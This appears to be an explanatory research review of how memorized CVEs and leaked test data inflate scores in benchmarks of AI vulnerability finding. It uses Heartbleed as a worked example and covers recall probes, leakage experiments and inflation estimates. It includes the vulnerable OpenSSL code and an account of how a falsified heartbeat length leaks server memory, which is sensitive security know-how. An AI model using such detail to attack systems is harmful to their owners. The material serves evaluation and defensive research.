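# Memorization of famous CVEs and contamination in tests of AI vulnerability finding

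## What is a contaminated vulnerability-finding test?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal passwords. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually gets an entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An entry is also called a CVE. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by kind. Its entries, known as CWEs or weakness classes, include path traversal (CWE-22) and SQL injection (CWE-89). Thousands of CVEs can fall under one CWE.

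Large language models learn from huge collections of text and code, much of it from the public internet. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Testing whether a model can find vulnerabilities requires cases with known answers, and old CVEs are easy to get because somebody has already found, explained and fixed those flaws, mostly in public. But if a CVE predates the model's cutoff, the training data may include the test case, its answer, or some text that gives the answer away. A test with this problem is contaminated, and the model can answer correctly from memory instead of by analyzing the code. Most of the models that researchers have checked for contamination date from 2024 and 2025, so the published numbers describe systems older than the best ones of late 2026.

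### The usual tasks and their scores

The simplest test shows the model one function and asks whether it is vulnerable. According to a survey cited in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), 88% of studies of machine learning for vulnerability detection take this form. Dataset builders usually get the answers from the project's own history. They find the commit (a recorded change to the source code) that fixed a CVE, then label the old version of each changed function vulnerable and the new version safe. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built the PrimeVul dataset similarly, but with stricter rules about which changed functions count. It holds 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They also made vulnerable-patched pairs, each containing the same function before and after its fix, to test whether a model can tell the two apart.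 GPT-4 did no better on the pairs than random guessing.

Locating a flaw is harder, since the model isn't told which function to examine. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave models a whole repository (a project's complete source code), read-only search commands and a general description of one weakness class. The model had to name the files at fault, and the answer key was the set of source files that the security fix changed. The 500 cases come from public advisories from 2016 to 2026. The prompts leave out the advisory text and the CVE number, but either could still be in the training data.

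Reproducing a known flaw means writing an input that triggers it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) supplies a description of the flaw and the unpatched code for each of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. It builds the programs with sanitizers, tools that add checks so that a hidden memory error causes a visible crash. An input counts only if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. The later *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires one agent to find a flaw, trigger it and then patch it.

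CyberGym tests models with four levels of help. Level 0 gives only the code, level 1 adds a description of the vulnerability, level 2 adds a trace of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch. These levels can also serve as a scale for contamination, since a model tested at level 1 that has memorized the patch effectively has level 3 help.

Reproduction yields a plain success rate. For the other tasks researchers mostly report precision, recall and F1. Suppose a test holds 100 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a model flags 12, of which 6 really are vulnerable. Precision is the share of flagged functions that deserve it, 6/12 = 0.50. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, 6/10 = 0.60 (recall in this sense has nothing to do with memory). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

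F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

Accuracy would be 90%, because the model also correctly labels 84 harmless functions "not vulnerable". A program that gave that answer every time would get 90% too, so Ding and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure. They also doubt F1. Almost all real code is harmless, so a tool with a respectable F1 can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

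### Heartbleed, step by step

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has an optional heartbeat feature that lets one computer check that the other is still there. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defines the format. A heartbeat request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes that state the payload's length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the payload, or drop the message without replying if the stated length is too large.

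OpenSSL's code left out that last rule. These are the decisive lines, with new comments:

```c
n2s(p, payload);          /* read the length that the sender states */
pl = p;                   /* pl marks where the payload begins */
/* ... */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);  /* copy that many bytes into the reply */
```

Despite its name, the variable `payload` holds the payload's stated length. Suppose an attacker sends a one-byte payload with 16 bytes of padding but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. `memcpy` starts at the payload and copies 65,535 bytes. Only the first 17 arrived with the request. The other 65,518 come from the adjacent server memory, and the server sends them to the attacker. They can include private keys and passwords, according to *SECADV 20140407*, a page on OpenSSL's wiki. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards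 institute NIST, describes the flaw as a chain in which a missing check lets a false length through, the length gives `memcpy` the wrong size, and the copy runs past the end of the data.

The fix compares the stated length with what arrived:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;             /* drop the message */
```

In the example, the left side comes to 65,554 and the message is 20 bytes long, so a patched server drops it. A competent reader who had never heard of Heartbleed could spot the flaw in the first set of lines, and so could a model. A right answer on this function could therefore come from real analysis, but it isn't good evidence of it, because the model could have used many other clues.

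### What a model may have read

Every copy of OpenSSL from version 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f contains the vulnerable code. Nothing in the code marks the flaw, which went unreported for two years after the code was released. A model trained on the code alone would therefore learn what the function looks like, but not what is wrong with it.

The fix commit reveals nearly everything about the vulnerability. Henson's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* changed the same code in two files, `ssl/t1_lib.c` and `ssl/d1_both.c`, and its commit message mentions the missing check, the leak of up to 64 KB and the CVE. The OpenSSL (2014) advisory describes the missing check and lists the affected versions. It names no file or function, but it is still enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a function called `tls1_process_heartbeat`. On the day of disclosure, Hoger's (2014) mailing-list post, *OpenSSL 1.0.1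 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, gave the CVE number alongside links to the advisory and the commit. Short texts like this connect the other documents to each other.

Explanations followed within a day. The blog post *attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014) printed the message format, named one of the files and showed lines from the patch. *COP4610*, Florida State University's operating systems course notes, reprints much of the faulty function. *Use of a version of OpenSSL with Heartbleed*, the help page for a rule in the code-scanning tool CodeQL, marks the `memcpy` line with the comment "BAD: overflow here" and lists the CVE number and two weakness classes below it. That page gives nearly everything a test on this bug would ask for.

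Material for the reproduction task is public too. Google's *Finding Heartbleed* is a tutorial on catching the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of random inputs until something breaks. It names the version to download and the crash report to expect. The OpenSSL wiki page links to small programs that send a malformed heartbeat to a server. (It also misprints the CVE number as CVE-2014-1060, so a search of training data for the correct number could miss it.)

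Benchmarks can also end up in training data. Ding and colleagues released PrimeVul on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and if a training run picks up such a dataset, it gets both the questions and the labels. Some tests reveal their answers even to a model that hasn't trained on them. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) points out that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of over 80,000 artificial test programs, contain the weakness class, so a model can read the answer from the name.

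How much any of this helps depends on the task:

| Text that the model remembers | Judging the function | Locating the files | Writing a crashing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code, no label | No help | Little help | Little help |
| Fix commit | Gives the answer | Gives the answer | Shows which field to falsify |
| Advisory | Gives the answer if the function's name is visible | Narrows the search to heartbeat code | Hints at the method |
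| Explainer or notes with the code | Gives the answer | Often gives the answer | Shows which field to falsify |
| Public test program | Gives the answer if the function's name is visible | Narrows the search | Gives most of the answer |
| Benchmark file with label | Gives the answer | Gives the answer if it records the file | Helps only if it includes an input |
| RFC 6520 or a CWE description | General pattern | General pattern | General pattern |

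### Remembering a case and knowing a kind of bug

A model can also learn something legitimate from the same texts. A reader who has understood the Heartbleed fix will ask, wherever a program copies data, whether the length came from outside and whether anything checked it. That question applies even to code that nobody has written yet, while knowing that `tls1_process_heartbeat` is faulty helps with only one function. Both kinds of knowledge come from training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out that any model that beats a random one got its ability from training data, so the data is not contamination just because it helps.

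Only memory of the item makes a score misleading, because people use the score to predict how well a model would find flaws in their own code, for which no fix commit exists. Knowledge of the pattern helps the model there, but memory of Heartbleed helps only if the code includes an old copy of OpenSSL.

Memory and analysis are hard to separate in practice. A model might remember only that OpenSSL's heartbeat code once had a flaw, then find the faulty line by analyzing the code. In a localization test, that memory would remove most of the difficulty, because the hard part is knowing where to look. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a model remembers a flaw. All but 21 of the 500 flaws that Priyanshu and colleagues used were public before 2026, yet the best of their 27 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, reached an F1 of only 0.229, and in 38.4% of cases no model named a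 single correct file. A weakness class alone may be too weak a cue for a model to recall whatever it has memorized.

Testing a model on patched code is one way to distinguish recall from analysis. A model that flags the heartbeat function because it recognizes the name will also flag the patched version, while a model that looks for the length check will find it there. *RealVuln* (2026) uses a similar idea. Its answer key for 26 public Python projects includes 120 traps, pieces of safe code that a scanner should not flag, because remembering that a file has flaws doesn't help a model recognize which parts of it are safe.

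This check can be wrong in either direction. The fix commit shows the old and new lines together, so a model that has memorized it could answer correctly on both versions without analysing either. A model can also fail on patched code for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, GPT-5.5 at the same setting named suspect files in 72% of the repaired repositories, but it may simply report too much.

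### Inflation, and why researchers have to estimate it

Inflation is the amount by which a score exceeds what the model would get on equally hard cases it had never seen. The model in the earlier example had an F1 of 0.55. If it had also memorized three of the four vulnerable functions it missed, it would flag 15 functions, 9 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 0.60, recall to 0.90 and F1 to 0.72, an inflation of 0.17.

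A table of results would show only the 0.72. The 0.55 is the score of a hypothetical model trained on the same data without those three answers. A developer could in principle train that model, but it would take a second training run. Outsiders can't check what went into the first. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, note that many providers no longer describe their training data in any detail. They reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found a leakage problem in more than a fifth. They used the label "likely present" for cases where the test data was public before the cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data, because nobody could prove that the model had seen it. The score doesn't show whether it had, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) observes, and agents with tools may also find answers during the test.

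What remains is comparison. *ConStat* (2024) gives a formal version:

estimated inflation = S(M) − H(R(M))

S(M) is model M's score on the suspect benchmark, and R(M) is its score on a reference benchmark. H converts R(M) into the score that a clean model of the same rank would get on the suspect benchmark. If M is at the 70th percentile of a group of comparison models on the reference benchmark, H returns the group's 70th-percentile score on the suspect one. If that score is 0.40 and M scored 0.55, the estimated inflation is 0.15. This method needs a clean comparison group, which *ConStat* says it cannot guarantee. If every model in the group was trained on text about Heartbleed, their scores have the same inflation as M's, and the subtraction cancels it out.

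Studies of vulnerability finding mostly use simpler comparisons. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) sorts its test CVEs into a "risky" set from before the model's knowledge cutoff and a "clean" set from after it. *PentestEval* (2025) makes much the same split. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) compares records that overlap with the training data to records that don't, and finds that the gain disappears on records without overlap. Outside security, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately contaminates models and measures how much accuracy rises. All of these comparisons use a substitute for the missing model, and the substitute differs in other ways too. Newer CVEs may be harder, and a model trained repeatedly on leaked answers may memorize them more strongly than one that saw them once in web data.

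## Can models recognize or recite famous vulnerable code?

A recall probe tests for memorization directly, rather than through its effect on scores as the comparisons above do. The tester withholds the information a model would need to work out the answer, so a correct answer must come from memory or luck. The probe can't show how much memorization inflates scores, because a model that remembers a case might have solved it anyway. But it doesn't need a second set of equally hard cases, and it usually takes only a short prompt per case.

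### Completing a text from its first half

The most direct test of memorization is to give a model the first half of a text and ask for the rest. Evertz and colleagues tried this on PrimeVul with seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 100 commits, they gave the model the project's name, the commit's ID and the first half of the commit message. For each of 100 functions, they replaced the commit message with the first half of the function's code.

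None of the seven models completed a single message or function correctly. The researchers also tried a looser standard, which accepted an answer if the number of different words it shared with the original was at least 75% of the number that appeared in either text. No answer met that standard either. Because the training that turns a model into an assistant might suppress recitation, they trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 complete commit messages, but it still didn't recite any. They also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, for addresses belonging to PrimeVul's repositories and found none. They concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case.

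That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The search covered only the Common Crawl snapshots listed in the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI published in 2020, years before any of the tested models came out. Developers also train models on collections of source code that don't come from Common Crawl. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) checked one such collection, The Stack, and found that it contained 61% of the repositories behind BugsC++, a set of bugs from C++ projects similar to those PrimeVul draws on.

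The sample is also small, so finding nothing in 100 random cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a model has memorized only a few of PrimeVul's cases, they are probably the famous ones, and a random sample would miss most of them.

Even the looser standard is strict. Henson's Heartbleed commit is titled "Add heartbeat extension bounds check". If a model asked to recall that title answered "Fix missing bounds check in heartbeat extension", its answer would describe the flaw but still count as a failure, because the two titles share only four of their eight different words, an overlap of 50%.

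*VEX-Bench* (2026) repeated the exercise on newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark tests whether agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a software component is exploitable in the program that uses it. Its cases come from public pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. When the models tried to complete text from these requests without web access, they showed no meaningful evidence of having memorized any of them.

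OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports the opposite for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects that a model has to resolve by editing the code. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, partly because some of the tests check for things that aren't in the bug report.

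These results are compatible. OpenAI shows that recitation happens on some tasks, but the rate could still be too low to show up in 100 random PrimeVul cases. SWE-bench Verified also draws on very popular repositories, and people have copied and discussed its tasks a great deal, while most PrimeVul functions belong to CVEs that got little attention. Heartbleed is probably closer to the SWE-bench tasks, but neither experiment tested it.

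### Measuring how predictable a text is

Completion gives a yes or a no. A finer measure uses the way language models work. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The tester can feed it an existing text and record how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The usual summary is the average negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

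NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have an NLL of 0. An NLL of 0.15 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 86%, and an NLL of 0.84 means about 43%. A text that a model has seen many times should have an unusually low NLL. The method requires the model's token probabilities, so it works best on models that anyone can download.

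A related measure is 5-gram accuracy. The tester picks points in a file, shows the model the text before each one, and counts how often the model produces the next five tokens exactly.

Ramos and colleagues applied both measures to five collections of bugs, none specifically about security. The best known is Defects4J, a 2014 set of bugs from Java projects. The researchers scored the repaired versions of the files, because those contain the answers, and compared them with code from GitHub repositories created in 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen.

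The clearest case of memorization was codegen-multi, a model from 2022. Its NLL on Defects4J was 0.15, and on the new Java code it was 5.63 times as high. It correctly predicted 82% of the 5-grams in Defects4J. Given the start of one repaired function, it produced the next dozen lines exactly, including the programmer's comments. It also predicted the code in SWE-bench Lite unusually well, even though that benchmark came out after the model. The benchmark uses older projects, and some of the fixes date from 2017, so its release date doesn't reliably indicate whether a model has seen its contents.

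Newer models showed much weaker signs of memorization. On GitBug-Java, a 2023 benchmark designed to avoid leakage, codegen-multi's NLL was 3.82 times as high as on Defects4J. Llama 3.1 70B's was only 1.27 times as high. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3.1's larger training set, which had 30 times as many tokens. The study shows that a model can memorize a bug benchmark word for word, but all the models it tested are now old, so its results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

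Scores like these need to be compared with scores on new code, because code is repetitive and the models got about 47% of 5-grams right even in the new Java repositories. That comparison can mislead too, because new projects may be written in a less familiar style, which alone would raise their NLL. Exact matching also misses code that is essentially the same as the original. In one file, Llama 3.1's output didn't count as a match because it added a line break.

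A more basic problem for vulnerabilities is that a low NLL on OpenSSL's heartbeat function would show only that a model had seen the code many times, not that it knew about the flaw.

### Giving the answer without the evidence

Other probes test whether a model can recall the answer without seeing the code. The OWASP Benchmark, from a nonprofit that works on software security, consists of 2,740 small Java programs, some with a planted flaw and some safe. Unlike the Juliet file names, names like BenchmarkTest00171 contain no hint of the answer, so a model that sees only the name can't do better than chance unless it has memorized the answers.

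In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave three models the programs' names and asked which were vulnerable. The models performed at chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. Answering "vulnerable" every time would also score 51.6%, since 1,415 of the programs are vulnerable.

This is good evidence that none of the three had memorized a usable list of names and labels, but weaker evidence that they hadn't memorized the programs. A five-digit number is a poor cue when thousands of names differ only in their digits, and a model might recognize a program from its code but not from its number. Xiong and Zhang also searched the records of 15,636 agent runs on the benchmark for phrases such as "I've seen this before". They found no run in which the agent claimed to have seen the test earlier, but a model can use what it remembers without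 mentioning it.

A similar probe exists for capture-the-flag challenges. These are security puzzles in which the player analyzes a program to recover a hidden string called the flag. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 27 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high school students, and 61 harder ones from the NYU-CTF collection. To test recall, they gave each model only a challenge's description, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag. They counted an answer as a partial match if it shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag.

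| Model | picoCTF, exact | picoCTF, partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.4% (2 of 27) | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| Codex | 0 | 18.5% (5 of 27) |

On NYU-CTF no model gave an exact flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%, or 2 of 61.

The two exact flags are hard to explain without memory. The partial matches are more doubtful, because a flag is often a phrase about its challenge, and a model could get four characters right by guessing from the description. When Opus 4.7 had the files, it solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges, so reciting a flag could account for at most two of those successes. Remembering a published walkthrough could account for more, since a model can know the method without knowing the string. Benkraouda and colleagues found that runs that solved a picoCTF challenge often skipped stages of the analysis, and only 6% of them included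 the stage of disassembling or decompiling the program. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the challenges are mostly easy and supply source code. (They looked into this further by renaming and rewording the challenges.)

### Naming the CVE

The most direct test is to show a model vulnerable code and ask which CVE it belongs to. This tests recall even though the model can see all of the code, because it can't work out a CVE number by analyzing code.

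*CheckerBench* (2026) ran this test on 100 CVEs in five programming languages, 53 of them in C or C++. Each prompt contained up to 16,000 characters of code from before the fix, without the patch, the weakness class or anything that stated where the code came from. The model had no tools. The instructions were to name a CVE only if the model recognized the specific case, and otherwise to answer "unknown".

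Claude Opus 4.8 named the right CVE in 10 of the 100 cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 8. There are hundreds of thousands of CVE numbers, so luck can't explain that. The researchers then replaced function and variable names with other meaningful names wherever they safely could. After that, each model recognized only one case. The models seem to have recognized the code mainly by the original names.

The 10% could overstate how many flaws the model remembers, because a model might recognize a small project from its names and give the only CVE it knows for that project without recalling the flaw. It could also be too low, because the test accepts only the exact CVE number. More than a third of the 300 tasks in the full benchmark come from the Linux kernel, which has thousands of CVEs, so a model could remember a kernel bug in detail and still not know its number. *CheckerBench* warns that a failure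 to name the CVE doesn't show that the model never saw it.

Recognition made little difference to the benchmark's main task, which is to write a rule that lets a code-scanning tool detect the flaw. With the names replaced, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 42% to 39% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 54% to 52%, with one attempt per case. But this task gives the model the patch, so remembering the fix adds almost nothing. The same memory could help much more in a test where the model has to find the flaw itself.

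*CheckerBench* didn't choose its CVEs for their fame. Nobody appears to have published a systematic version of this test for Heartbleed, Log4Shell (a 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j) or Shellshock (a 2014 flaw in the command shell Bash). The closest evidence is anecdotal, concerns lesser-known CVEs, and needs checking.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in mobile apps. It recorded 124 successful runs, and in six of them the agent named a specific CVE or a similar advisory number. Three of the six had opened the public advisory for CVE-2023-49105, a flaw in the file-sharing software ownCloud, during the test. Two named CVEs in another app, wallabag, that didn't match the flaws they had exploited. Only the remaining run, by Claude Opus 5, appears to have recalled a relevant CVE from memory, because it named the ownCloud CVE without opening an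 advisory page.

Famous CVEs are probably easier to recognize than the average one, since far more text about them exists. A model given a function called `tls1_process_heartbeat` can identify Heartbleed from the name alone, even if the code was not in its training data. A fair test would need to show each function with and without its identifying names, as *CheckerBench* did, and would need dozens of famous cases to give a meaningful percentage.

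### Knowing the answer without the text

A model that can't recite a function may still be able to identify it as vulnerable, because that takes a single word, while recitation requires every token to be right. Suppose a model has memorized a function so well that its top prediction is the correct token 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so it would fail almost every completion probe of that length.

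The model may also have learned that word from a text that doesn't contain the code, such as the OpenSSL advisory. A model trained only on the code, meanwhile, might recite it perfectly without having learned anything about the flaw. A completion probe can therefore miss memorized information that inflates scores, or detect memorized code that doesn't inflate them.

To detect the association, a tester has to ask for it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each problem description into small pieces, ordered from broad to specific. The model first gets the task's ID and a few pieces, then more in each round, but never the code, the tests or the fix. The grading has four levels, from no recall up to recall of the patch or tests themselves. The same scale would suit a CVE. In a version for Heartbleed, the tester might name only OpenSSL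 1.0.1f and the weakness class, out-of-bounds read, and grade the reply like this:

| Level of recall | A matching answer for Heartbleed |
|---|---|
| None | A guess about some other part of OpenSSL |
| File or symbol | `ssl/t1_lib.c`, or `tls1_process_heartbeat` |
| Repair logic | The fix compares the stated length with the length of the message that arrived |
| Patch or test | The added line, `if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)` |

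A model at the second level would fail the completion probe that Evertz and colleagues used, but it would already have most of what a localization test requires.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of recall is common outside security. *BenchChecker* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which several leading models were good at naming the right file for SWE-bench Verified problems without being told how the repository was organized. The models must have remembered the file's path, but not necessarily the bug. A programmer who knows a project well can often guess from a bug report which file is responsible, and a model might do the same.

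A test of whether a model remembers a vulnerability has to allow for such guesses. For example, a tester can give the model the names of five functions from the same file, without their code, and ask which one a security fix changed. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but a model with no memory of the case could do better, because a function called `parse_header` sounds riskier than one called `print_usage`. The tester can estimate how much guessing from names helps by asking the same question about flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model picked the right function 45% of the time for old flaws and 30% for new ones, about 15 points would come from memory, provided the names in both groups were equally easy to guess from.

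## How much can leaked test cases raise a score?

Researchers can measure how much memorization raises a score by adding test cases to one model's training data and comparing its score with that of a model trained without them.

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and judged that 20 contained data leakage, which affected all the results in 15 papers and some of the results in 5. They rated another 27 as "likely" cases. Only 10 of these 47 papers discussed the problem. The figures are rough because the review also covers topics such as jailbreaking chatbots, and reviewers often disagreed about leakage before they talked it over. Their initial agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review counts the studies whose scores leakage could have inflated, but does not measure by how much.

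### Leaking the answers deliberately

To measure how much leaked test cases can raise a score, Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) CodeT5+, a small code model with 220 million parameters, to judge whether a function is vulnerable. They used three public datasets of labelled C and C++ functions, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, and set aside 20% of each as a test set. For each dataset, they trained one model without any test cases and five others with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set, labels included, added to the training data. Each training run made ten passes over the data.

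F1 rose almost linearly with the share of the test set that was leaked. At 20% leakage, F1 was 0.08 to 0.11 higher than with none.

Simple arithmetic predicts a straight line. Let L be the leaked share of the test, m the model's score on leaked cases, and b the score it would get without any leakage. If the leaked cases are no easier than the rest, then:

score = L × m + (1 − L) × b

inflation = L × (m − b)

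This is only approximate for F1, which isn't an average over cases. But a rise of 0.08 to 0.11 at L = 0.2 implies that m − b was about 0.40 to 0.55. A model that starts near 0.5 can't gain much more than that, so CodeT5+ had probably learned nearly all of the leaked answers.

By the same formula, a 20% leak can add 0.10 to the score of a model that would otherwise get 0.50, but only 0.02 if the model would otherwise get 0.90. Subtracting 0.1 from the score of a strong 2026 model would therefore be too large a correction.

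The leaked share can be much larger than 20%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, have leaked. It recalculates scores by marking every leaked example wrong. This subtracts L × m instead of L × (m − b), so it overstates inflation whenever the model could have solved some of those examples without the leak.

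Evertz and colleagues ran the CodeT5+ experiment with one random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same number of extra functions from outside the test set. More data alone might have raised scores a little, although a 20% leak enlarges the training set by only about 7%.

CodeT5+ also read only the first 512 tokens of each function, and about half of the vulnerable functions are longer than that. In CVE-2014-2669, a flaw in the database PostgreSQL, the faulty line starts at token 692, so no analysis of the first 512 tokens could find it. A model that had memorized the label would still answer correctly.

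### Why ordinary training usually leaks less

For models that were trained on the test cases in ordinary web data, Evertz and colleagues' results seem more likely to be upper bounds than lower bounds, as the paper calls them. CodeT5+ was trained on each leaked function ten times, in the same format as the test and with the correct label, and was tested immediately afterwards. A large model is typically exposed to a vulnerability during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, as a commit or a blog post among trillions of other tokens. Much of its training may come later and overwrite what it learned.

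Experiments outside security show that this forgetting can be nearly complete. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that contamination had more effect in larger models and when test items appeared more often. But with enough further training, the effect could vanish, even after a whole test set had appeared 12 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found a lot of forgetting, but items that had appeared 144 times still raised scores measurably after the model had trained on a great deal of other text.

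Repeating leaked test cases more often in the training data doesn't always raise scores further. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), scores rose at first but began to fall at around ten repetitions, and at 20 some were lower than with no contamination. The point at which scores begin to fall may depend on the size of the model and of its training data.

A model can also memorize a test item without being able to use it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that measured memorization and use separately. A memorized item was more likely to raise the score when the model was larger or the item was repeated more often.

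This suggests that Heartbleed and an obscure CVE are very different cases. A typical PrimeVul function may appear in only a few copies of one project, which would fit with seven models failing to recite any such function. Heartbleed's faulty lines and their explanation appear on many pages, so a model's exposure to them may be closer to 144 repetitions than to one. None of these experiments used vulnerabilities, though, so this is a guess by analogy.

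A model could also be heavily exposed if its developer fine-tuned it on a public vulnerability dataset. That would resemble the CodeT5+ experiment much more closely than training on web data does. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on example answers tends to strengthen memorization, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can help it generalize.

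### A study that found no effect

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) reports a very different result from the CodeT5+ experiment. Its benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains a vulnerable and a patched code sample for each of 417 Linux kernel CVEs, or 834 samples in total. If a flaw involves several functions or a type definition elsewhere, the sample includes them. The CVEs comprise 314 from before 2025 and 103 from 2025.

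They tested eight base models, including GPT-4.1-mini, CodeLlama and Llama 3.1. They also fine-tuned each of three models separately on five vulnerability datasets, which made 15 variants. About 60% of the pre-2025 CVEs appear in at least one of those datasets, so the researchers could compare a variant's results on CVEs in its fine-tuning data with its results on other CVEs.

The models had no consistent advantage on CVEs they had seen. Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the LineVul dataset, improved by 33.2 points on seen CVEs and 36.0 on unseen ones. DeepSeek-R1-32B got worse on both. Only Llama 3.1 showed the pattern that memorization would produce, hardly changing on seen CVEs but getting worse on unseen ones.

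The temporal split showed no effect either. The base models averaged 44.3% on CVEs from before 2025 and 44.7% on those from 2025. Guessing would give 50%, but CWE-Trace counts a failure to answer as an error. The comparison is weak because it splits the CVEs at 2025 rather than at each model's knowledge cutoff. CodeLlama's training data ends around September 2022, so much of the pre-2025 set could have been new to it. The two periods also differ in their mix of weakness classes.

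### The same CVE but a different function

Zibaeirad and Vieira explain the result by distinguishing between shared CVEs and shared functions. A dataset and a benchmark can include the same CVE without sharing the vulnerable code.

Heartbleed shows how this can happen. Henson's fix changed code in `ssl/t1_lib.c`, a file that contains many other functions. Some datasets label every untouched function in such a file safe and list it under the same CVE. A model could therefore train on many examples tagged CVE-2014-0160, nearly all labelled safe, without ever seeing the faulty function. In the overlap with CWE-Trace, safe examples outnumbered vulnerable ones by 51 to 1. For LineVul, the researchers checked eight shared CVEs and found that the vulnerable function was never in the training set. In another dataset, MegaVul, shared CVEs often referred to different functions in different parts of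 the kernel.

They also found that about 30% of the overlapping samples had the wrong weakness class. Given these problems together, they estimated that 84% of the overlapping samples contained nothing useful to memorize.

Their own numbers don't support that estimate. They count 88 samples with a wrong class and 49 from LineVul, which add up to at most 137 of 281, or 49%, if no sample belongs to both groups. The LineVul figure also assumes that all 49 samples are like the eight CVEs they checked. A wrong weakness class doesn't change the answer to a yes-or-no question, since a function labeled "vulnerable, CWE-416" is still vulnerable if the right class is CWE-362.

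A CVE number that appears in both the training data and the test set is poor evidence that a model has seen the answer, so a study that counts such overlaps as contamination will overstate it.

### Could this study have detected memorization?

Most of the models in CWE-Trace scored close to chance, and the best reached 52.1%, so there was very little above-chance accuracy for memorization to explain. Several models gave nearly the same answer regardless of the code. Without a hint about the weakness class, DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 96% of both the vulnerable and the patched samples from before 2025. GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 6% of the vulnerable ones and called nearly all the patched ones safe.

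Testing on vulnerable-patched pairs also hides one kind of memory. A model that only recognizes a function will flag both versions and score 50% on the pair, the same as by guessing. Memory can raise the main accuracy figure only if the model remembers enough to tell the versions apart. CWE-Trace is therefore a good test of analysis, but equal scores on seen and unseen CVEs don't rule out recognition.

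Memory can help a model even when its score is low, as an experiment on ordinary code tasks shows. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task was scored both with and without exposure to its fact.

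| Model | Task | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% |

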